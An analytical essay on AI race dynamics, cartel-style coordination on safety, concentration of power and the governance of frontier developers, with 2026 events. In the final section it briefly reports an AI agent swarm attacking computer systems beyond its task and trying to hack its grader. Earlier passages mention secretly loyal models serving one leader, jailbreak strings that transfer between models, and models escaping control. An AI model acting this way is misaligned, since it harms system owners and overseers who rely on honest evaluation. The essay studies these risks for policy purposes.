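In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the danger, as does greater hostility between them. The number of teams makes no difference when skill matters so much that even teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, take full precautions. Adding teams reduces the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to finish first among five teams than among two. Armstrong and colleagues thought such cases too unusual to justify splitting teams up, and suggested encouraging teams to merge.

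Every team has reason to want an agreement, at least before it knows who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff when all capabilities are public. With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 33% and each team is equally likely to win, so each team's expected payoff is about 0.07. If all five agreed to take full precautions, it would be 0.2.

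Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities. This complicates any agreement, because developers can hardly check on each other without also learning who is ahead. If the agreement then collapsed, they might race harder than if they had never talked.

### What newer models add

In the 2013 model, each team has fixed resources and decides only how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, so it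 may as well try to win.

Their results also show that in markets with few companies, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because it can then pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Investor exclusivity would at best limit the number of competitors. If it leaves a rival short of money but still racing, it could make that rival less careful.

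Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on the effect. His model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster at any developer destroys the value of every developer. Each developer counts only its own losses, so it goes faster than the group would want. With one more developer, each has another competitor whose prize it could take and another whose losses it ignores.

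| Developers | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the model's settings so that three developers would produce that figure, so the table is not a forecast, but comparing its rows is still useful. Going from three developers to two reduces the risk by 22 percentage points, while keeping all three and binding them to a common rule reduces it by 69. If only one of the three slows to the common pace, its rivals slow down a little too, but the risk is still 57%.

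The table assumes that adding developers does not increase the risk if they all go at the same pace. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of risk, developers may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

If Gan is roughly right, having fewer developers matters mainly because it might make a common rule possible, though even two developers may fail to establish one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The more capable company's lead over safety research determines the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

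Both companies race if that risk is low, but they can restrain themselves without a contract if it is high. The leader then goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder if companies can hide new models before releasing them, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

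### How cartels hold together

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members all gain from keeping prices high but are each tempted to undercut the others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard result. Suppose *n* identical companies sell the same product and share a profit of π in each period. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once. A price war follows, after which no company makes a profit.

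How tempting this is depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. A patient company has a δ close to 1. Cooperation holds if a share of the profit forever is worth at least as much as all of it once:

(π ÷ n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

The sum in brackets equals 1 ÷ (1 − δ), so the condition becomes:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With more companies, each has a smaller share to lose if coordination fails and more sales to take from rivals by defecting. Each also has more rivals to monitor. If all *n* companies monitor each other, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.

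| Equal companies | Minimum discount factor | Pairs to monitor | Longest time a breach can go unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 0.9 | 45 | 1 year |

The last column assumes that a company values a payoff of 1 next year at 0.9 today, and extends a formula that Ivaldi and colleagues give for two companies. The results show that quick detection can make up for a larger number of companies. Ten companies that notice a breach within a month are better placed to keep an agreement than two that take seven years. An outside inspector would also reduce the work of monitoring, since it could visit ten companies instead of leaving them to watch each other in 45 pairs.

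Laboratory experiments in which volunteers run imaginary companies support the idea that coordination is easier among fewer companies. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion between two companies but never among four or five. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with new experiments on 368 people, and found that collusion fell when the number of companies rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

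These results concern *tacit* collusion, in which companies cooperate without an explicit agreement. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that letting participants talk raised profits whatever the number of companies. AI developers can discuss safety openly, subject to antitrust law, so their number may affect coordination less than the experiments without communication suggest.

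### Where safety differs from prices

A developer that cheats on a safety agreement may gain a permanent lead, particularly if its new model speeds up its own research. The other developers can respond by racing again, but they may never catch up, whereas a company that cheats on a cartel gains only until the price war removes its advantage.

Suppose that cheating gives a developer 80% of all the industry's future profits (an invented figure), while keeping the agreement gives it an equal share. More patience no longer helps, because the lead also pays off in every future period. Fear of a disaster still could. If cheating causes a disaster with probability *p*, and the agreement would have prevented one, a developer will keep its word only if:

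(1 − p) × 0.8 ≤ 1/n

*p* has to be at least 37.5% with two developers, 75% with five, and 87.5% with ten. Having fewer developers makes an agreement easier to keep, but even two developers have to believe that cheating is extremely dangerous.

Ivaldi and colleagues found a similar problem in markets where an invention can drive existing companies out, because a company that may not survive has less reason to protect its future profits. If there is a 10% chance in each period that an outsider's invention will wipe out the cartel's members, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.56 for two companies and from 0.8 to 0.89 for five. For ten it reaches 1, which makes cooperation practically impossible. They concluded that antitrust authorities have less reason to worry about collusion in innovative markets. The same reasoning is grounds for being less confident that AI developers will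 cooperate on safety.

A safety breach is also harder to see than a price cut, which customers quickly learn of. A developer can train a model for months before anyone outside knows. Developers may also disagree about what counts as a breach, because two sensible teams could run different tests on the same model.

The comparison with cartels overstates the difficulty of safety coordination in one respect. A disaster at one AI developer could harm all of them, including the one that cheated, whereas a cartel member loses nothing if its rivals' products are dangerous.

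### A single project

If going from five developers to two helps, going to one might help more. A single developer would have no rivals, so it could delay a release for as long as testing took. It could assign all the best safety researchers to the most capable model, and governments would have only one organisation to inspect and protect from theft. In Gan's model, a developer with no competitors would choose the same pace as three developers under a common rule, because it would bear all the losses from a disaster.

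OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

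The 2013 race model shows how much such a promise could reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose three teams know that their capabilities are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.1, and that hostility is at its maximum of 1. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it takes few precautions and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the runner-up stops competing, the leader is 0.8 ahead of the remaining rival and the chance falls to 20%. Any help the runner-up then gave the leader would increase the lead further.

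But the charter does not define a value-aligned or safety-conscious project, or name anyone outside OpenAI who could decide whether a rival qualified. The promise would have no effect if two leading developers each thought they were the careful one. Keeping it would also be hardest for OpenAI just when success seems close and the rewards look largest.

OpenAI has put less emphasis on the idea since then. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he also wanted to keep power out of the hands of a few companies. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the new document doesn't explicitly withdraw the promise, and the charter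 is still on OpenAI's website. In September, Altman hinted at a safety pact with other AI companies, which would keep the companies separate (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credited competition with driving progress and helping prevent concentrated power.

Having no rivals would not be enough to make a project careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that two competing developers may release a model early when a single owner of both would wait. But even a monopolist makes the right choice for society only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the benefits. Suppose a model earns its developer 1 unit of benefit and gives customers another 3. The developer receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should also bear a quarter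 of the harm from a disaster. If it would bear only a hundredth, it will release the model too early even without competitors.

Choi and colleagues also found that competition can cause the opposite problem. Each company may wait for the other to release its model first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A joint owner would sometimes release both models sooner and learn more from them.

### Whether fewer rivals would race less

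In the 2013 model with public capabilities, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. If the team with a capability of 1.1 drops out of the example, the chance of disaster stays at 90%. If a leader with a capability of 1.9 had nine followers at 1.1 or below, the chance would be only 20%. Extra teams are dangerous in this model because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

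Investor exclusivity is therefore a poor way to make the race less intense, because it mainly threatens weak or new developers. Removing those developers could leave the two leaders as close together as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic show how hard two close rivals can push each other. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without their rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blamed the split between them for a race towards ever more powerful models. These are journalists' judgements, and Google, Meta and others were competing at the same time. But hostility is one of the main sources of danger in the 2013 model, and removing smaller developers would not reduce the hostility between these two.

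A large gap between developers has its own risks. A developer that no longer expects to win by being careful may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human players to develop less safely. In cartel theory, a company with a 10% share of the profits will cooperate only if its discount factor is at least 0.9, the same threshold as for ten equal companies. Reducing the industry to one dominant developer and one much weaker rival could therefore leave an agreement just as fragile as before, unless the dominant developer gave its rival a larger share of the profits.

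Foreign developers would also remain. Suppose three American and three Chinese companies are at the frontier, and one of the American companies closes. The minimum discount factor falls only from 0.83 to 0.80, and ten of the 15 pairs still need monitoring, most of them across a border. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier, but some could get closer if the leaders slowed for long enough.

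There is also little reason to expect the most careful developers to survive. Investors choose companies that they expect to make money, and precautions take time. OpenAI's reported list included Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its purpose, and Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026. If the list had worked as critics feared, the industry would have been smaller but might have lost some of the people most in favor of an agreement. Conversely, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that adding a cautious public developer can sometimes improve the outcome, because private companies may become more careful in response.

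## The case that concentration entrenches unaccountable power

Two or three developers that can agree on safety tests can also agree to fight a new law or to keep their best models for themselves. People who fear concentration often accept that a small group coordinates more easily, but doubt that anyone outside it could hold it accountable. Their argument has four premises: frontier AI gives its owners economic and political power, fewer owners means fewer people who can check that power, public institutions cannot easily provide that check instead, and an early lead may be hard to reverse.

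### How AI could give a few people power

Leaders who abuse their power have usually needed the cooperation of many other people, including soldiers who can refuse an order and officials who can leak it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI would remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They worried about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, and about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everybody else. They also worried that a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

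The number of developers matters most for the risk of exclusive access. If five companies have similar models and sell them widely, a conspirator at one of them faces opponents with comparable tools. The number matters less for the risk of obedience, because a president who wanted personally loyal machines in the army could order them from any of ten suppliers. The argument also depends on AI taking over much of the work of armies and ministries, which it has not done yet.

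A developer can gain great power without a coup, for instance by deciding which industries get its best model first. Altman accepts this premise. When OpenAI filed to list its shares, he argued against leaving AI to a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

### The checks that rivals provide

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that a lone developer would have more resources than any one of several projects. They add that it would have no Western rivals, whose engineers would have the skill and motive to expose its malpractice. With no competitor to take its customers, it would have little reason to sell its most advanced systems, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. It would probably also grow closer to the US government, because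 a president can work closely with one project more easily than with six.

Some invented figures show how much each rival might add. Suppose each has a 30% chance of discovering that a developer has hidden a dangerous fault. With one rival, the chance that somebody discovers it is 30%. With two it is 51%, and with four it is 76%:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The first rival adds 30 percentage points and the fourth adds only 10, so going from five developers to four lowers the figure much less than going from two to one. The calculation assumes that the rivals act independently. Two rivals that rent chips from the same supplier, and fear offending it, would add less than two independent ones.

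Hadshar and Davidson thought centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, but called this a very uncertain guess. They compared several projects with one, whereas investor exclusivity could at most remove a few independent developers. Their argument therefore applies only weakly to exclusivity unless other pressures are already pushing the industry towards a single company.

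Governments could try to use rules to make up for the lack of competitors. Forethought suggested, for example, that a single project could be required to let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish its risk analyses, and accept limits on political lobbying. But a government can drop these rules later, perhaps at the project's request, whereas a company with competitors has to keep offering good products whatever the government does.

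The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argued in its 2023 report *AI in the Public Interest* that the companies that already dominate cloud computing, data and online platforms can use that position to control AI too. A start-up that rents its computers from one competitor and reaches customers through another can't easily challenge either. Hanley, a legal analyst at the institute, and Rao extended this distrust to safety in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the big developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

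### Whether an early lead would last

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the costs of AI favour large companies, because training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger developer can charge less and still have more to spend on its next model. Korinek and Vipra warned that the market might "tip" towards one or two companies, and that a company that owns several stages of production could use one to hold back rivals in another.

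A lead could grow even faster once AI does most AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October 2026 filing, this is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Suppose one developer is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research four times as fast. By the time a rival reaches the same level three months later, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap between their models is four times as large. In those three months, the leader could do things that nobody else could prevent.

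No developer has held such a lead so far. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI despite starting late, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. The premise therefore depends on AI research working differently than it has until now. The worry is reasonable, since developers are spending heavily to bring about that change, but training costs alone have not produced a permanent leader.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

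Somebody inside a developer might restrain it if competitors cannot. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, divides control between the seven co-founders and a trust. The founders jointly hold a single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Other voting shareholders hold the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these shareholders generally cannot affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

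The founders' share of the vote does not shrink when the company sells more shares. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. They lose this voting power once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so the founders could end up controlling the company while owning very little of it.

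The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would weigh the public's interests against shareholders' when a decision could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. If four directors agreed to stop a release, they could presumably do so even if every founder objected.

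Several details weaken this check:

- The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that it can stop company decisions, but it would probably have to do so through the directors it appoints.
- The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also found that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. That left its directors level with the other three, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.
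- Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters, and many of them presumably also own stock that would fall in value if Anthropic stopped releasing models.

It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would have to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring it. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

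A stronger trust would raise its own accountability problem. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes people in the trustees' position as "answerable to nobody but themselves". The title refers to the ice cream company whose independent board fought for years with its owner, Unilever. Shareholders can judge a manager by profits, but there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity, so a company can't easily reward trustees who pursue it or notice those who don't. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). That made the trustees answerable to investors, who might well want less caution.

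Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. This lets them put safety first but leaves them to decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

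### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's control of SpaceX

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. In October 2025 California's attorney general obtained a written agreement that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release, even if the model met OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper this is a clearer veto than any at Anthropic. The agreement also shows that public officials can add a check when a company needs their consent.

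The people who hold the veto are less independent than its wording suggests. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to step in to reverse that decision. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that these companies have to publish little about their governance. A commentator in Fortune expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms made a stock market listing difficult.

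On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had fired him then left the board. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, had led to the firing, so the episode is an imperfect test of a safety veto. But it shows that a board's legal right to remove a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors side with him.

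When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, Elon Musk was chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote him if he wants to release a version of Grok that his engineers consider dangerous. Courts and regulators can still restrain him, as can customers and staff by leaving.

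### How investors and suppliers change these checks

An exclusive investor could in theory monitor a developer well, but it gives up its best threat, which is to fund a rival. A fund with money in only one developer has a strong reason to watch for recklessness there, and the developer may trust it with more information than it would give a fund that also backs a rival. But suppose the fund has $500 million left to invest and dislikes how OpenAI tests its models. It could put the money into Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence and tell OpenAI why. If it has promised not to back those companies, it can only complain or keep its money.

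Large suppliers have more leverage than funds because they can withhold chips. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, already a supplier and lender to Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing. Google's share purchase halved the financing that Anthropic could still request from it, to $10 billion. Neither company has votes in Anthropic, but either could disrupt its operations.

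The companies behind leading AI developers are unlikely to hold them back for the sake of safety. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Bloomberg Law that leading developers depend on companies they might otherwise displace, and that those companies have the incentive and ability to protect their existing businesses. A cloud company might therefore hold back a developer that threatened its software sales, but press a developer that paused for safety to resume work.

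Anthropic's computing commitments add to the pressure, because most of them fall due whether or not it releases a new model. This makes meeting revenue targets more important. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

### What concentration could cost AI safety

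Concentration could make AI more dangerous even if every developer's leaders were honest and public-spirited. If most hospitals, banks and power companies run on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them at once. Something similar happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries.

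Suppose that any developer's model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, and that failures are independent.

| | One developer | Five equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of systems that fail | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one developer's model fails | 1% | 4.9% |
| Chance that every system fails together | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

In this example, adding developers makes total failure far less likely, though it does not reduce the average damage. This matters because a country can cope with losing a fifth of its systems more easily than with losing all of them.

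Real models are not independent, however. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that strings of text designed to defeat the safety training of small open models also worked on models from OpenAI and Google. They rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, so variety still gave some protection. Developers can also share a weakness outside their models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the relationships between AI companies into layers that include capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models. Five developers that depend on one chip factory share a single point of failure in the hardware layer, even if each has its own model.

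Fewer developers would probably also mean fewer approaches to safety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep much more capable systems under control, so it helps if separate teams try different ones and check each other's results for flaws. Forethought noted that competitors may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Krishnamurthy cites economists who think "divided technical leadership" can lead to useful inventions. He also describes how Amazon's deal with the developer Adept and Google's with Character.AI moved talent and technology to larger companies, as Microsoft's deal with Inflection did. Such deals leave fewer people free to choose what to study. A single large laboratory could run several approaches side by side and share its failures more openly than rivals do, but its chief executive could cancel all but one of them.

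Researchers who object to their employer's decisions need somewhere else to work. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. With only one frontier developer, he would have had to choose between keeping quiet and giving up work on the most capable models. Being able to work elsewhere can also protect a chief executive. During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who followed him, which made the staff's threat to leave believable.

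Concentration also leaves regulators, who rely on companies for much of their technical knowledge, with fewer companies to consult. If there are ten developers and one says a safety rule is impossible to follow, the regulator can ask the other nine. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, while technology trade groups opposed it. Legislators therefore knew that at least one leading developer thought it could comply.

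A small group also finds it easier to lobby. Suppose blocking a rule is worth $100 million to the industry and costs $30 million in lobbying. If the industry consisted of two equal companies, each would gain $50 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign by itself. With ten equal companies, each would gain only $10 million and would hope that another paid. The features that help a few developers coordinate on safety also help them lobby.

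### Whether many developers would be any safer

The most serious reply is that more developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. The table above supports this when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, such as a model escaping control or a thief stealing it and using it to build a weapon. Five developers are then almost five times as dangerous as one (second row). But if the harm comes from everyone depending on the same flawed system, one developer is far worse (third row). People who disagree about concentration often have different kinds of disaster in mind.

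Theft is an example of the first kind. A single project would have fewer security systems for a spy to attack, and it could probably get more help from the government. But Forethought pointed out that it would also draw more determined attacks, perhaps sooner, and that a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Governments could also require strong security at every developer. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that one project's models would be harder to steal but more tempting, and did not know which effect would be larger. They thought centralisation was more likely to stop weaker thieves than China.

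Another reply is that a regulator can watch three companies more closely than thirty. This is true of inspections, since the same number of experts can spend ten times as long at each. But penalties can be harder to impose when there are fewer companies. If one of five equal developers breaks the rules, a regulator can suspend it and the others can serve most of its customers. If there is only one developer, suspending it would shut off services that hospitals, businesses and perhaps the regulator itself depend on.

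Large passenger jets offer a comparison, since the West has only two main manufacturers. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety certification work to Boeing's own employees before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the plane before the United States did. Having so few companies to oversee did not make the US regulator strict, although Boeing's importance as an exporter and employer may have influenced the regulator as much as the number of its competitors did.

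Competition has not made developers accountable so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX compete hard, yet founders have kept or gained control at several of them. Investors who want shares in a successful company tend to accept this. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little financial reason to demand a vote.

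Competition can weaken precautions. Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would relax their safeguards as they lost customers to open Chinese models that answer almost anything. A customer or employee who can leave for a rival has some influence over a developer, but only on issues they notice and care about. An employee may leave over poor safety testing, but most customers will never learn of it.

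The number of developers and how each one is governed are separate problems, but investor exclusivity could make both worse. It could keep out new laboratories that might try a different form of governance, while it does not threaten Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Founders hold most of the votes at all three, and none has an outside trust or foundation that can replace its directors.

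## What happened when developers tried to coordinate in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly favoured coordinating to slow AI development. This was a very favourable test of the view that a small group of developers can coordinate, but by early December no joint limit on development had become public.

### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' replies

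On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

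He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI would behave. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
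- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and had started working with them by late November. It couldn't do the rest alone. But evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep, because an evaluator working inside a company could see a secret training run months before a rival would.

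Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, each welcomed the proposal the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, "or at least enable" them with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates this reply to two days after the essay. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the talks had begun before Amodei published his essay.

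Only Anthropic had made a commitment. The other leaders' statements required little of them, and they could later say they had supported a different version of the plan. The talks were more serious, but no terms have become public. The three companies may have discussed how to test models or report accidents without reaching the question of pace. Anthropic made its promise about evaluators to the public, so its rivals have no contract to enforce if it changes its mind.

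Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members had already agreed in 2025 to share information about threats to their models and weaknesses in them. This was easier to agree on than slowing down, which could make a developer lose its lead, because passing on a warning loses it few customers.

### The testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned

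In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had already run their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August, including findings that were unflattering to the company whose models were tested. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

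The two companies also came close to signing a formal agreement to test each other's models, though little public information about it is available. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a summary of the reporting from a podcast, The AI Daily Brief. According to that summary, the companies reached the stage of formal contracts before the deal "was abandoned for unknown reasons". Musk has since suggested something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

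Ehsan suggests some possible reasons for the failure, though the companies did not give these reasons themselves. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak and how its safeguards work. It could also use the model's outputs to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. Distillation seems a less convincing obstacle, because a rival can already collect outputs as an ordinary customer, even if the terms of service forbid it. Both risks would be greater if the companies tested models before release, whereas in the 2025 exchange they gave each other access to models that were already public.

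Legal liability may have been a bigger problem. Suppose OpenAI warns Anthropic in writing that a new model gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and Anthropic releases it anyway. If an attack follows, the victims' lawyers can use the warning to show that Anthropic knew about the danger. Musk said of a company in this position that "the liability in that case would be enormous". If Anthropic had never invited the test, the warning would not exist. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against a test that its safety researchers wanted.

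Having fewer developers would not remove any of these obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic did not complete their agreement even though it involved only two companies, the fewest possible. An independent tester would help with the loss of secrets because it has no competing model to improve. The written warning would remain, but if the law required every developer to accept outside tests, no company could avoid the warnings by refusing to be tested.

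### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would restrain itself without waiting for other developers. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh noted that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

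The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model of the race, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

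The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare for the next large run. When that run starts in January, it may use better methods than it would have in November, which recovers much of the lost time.

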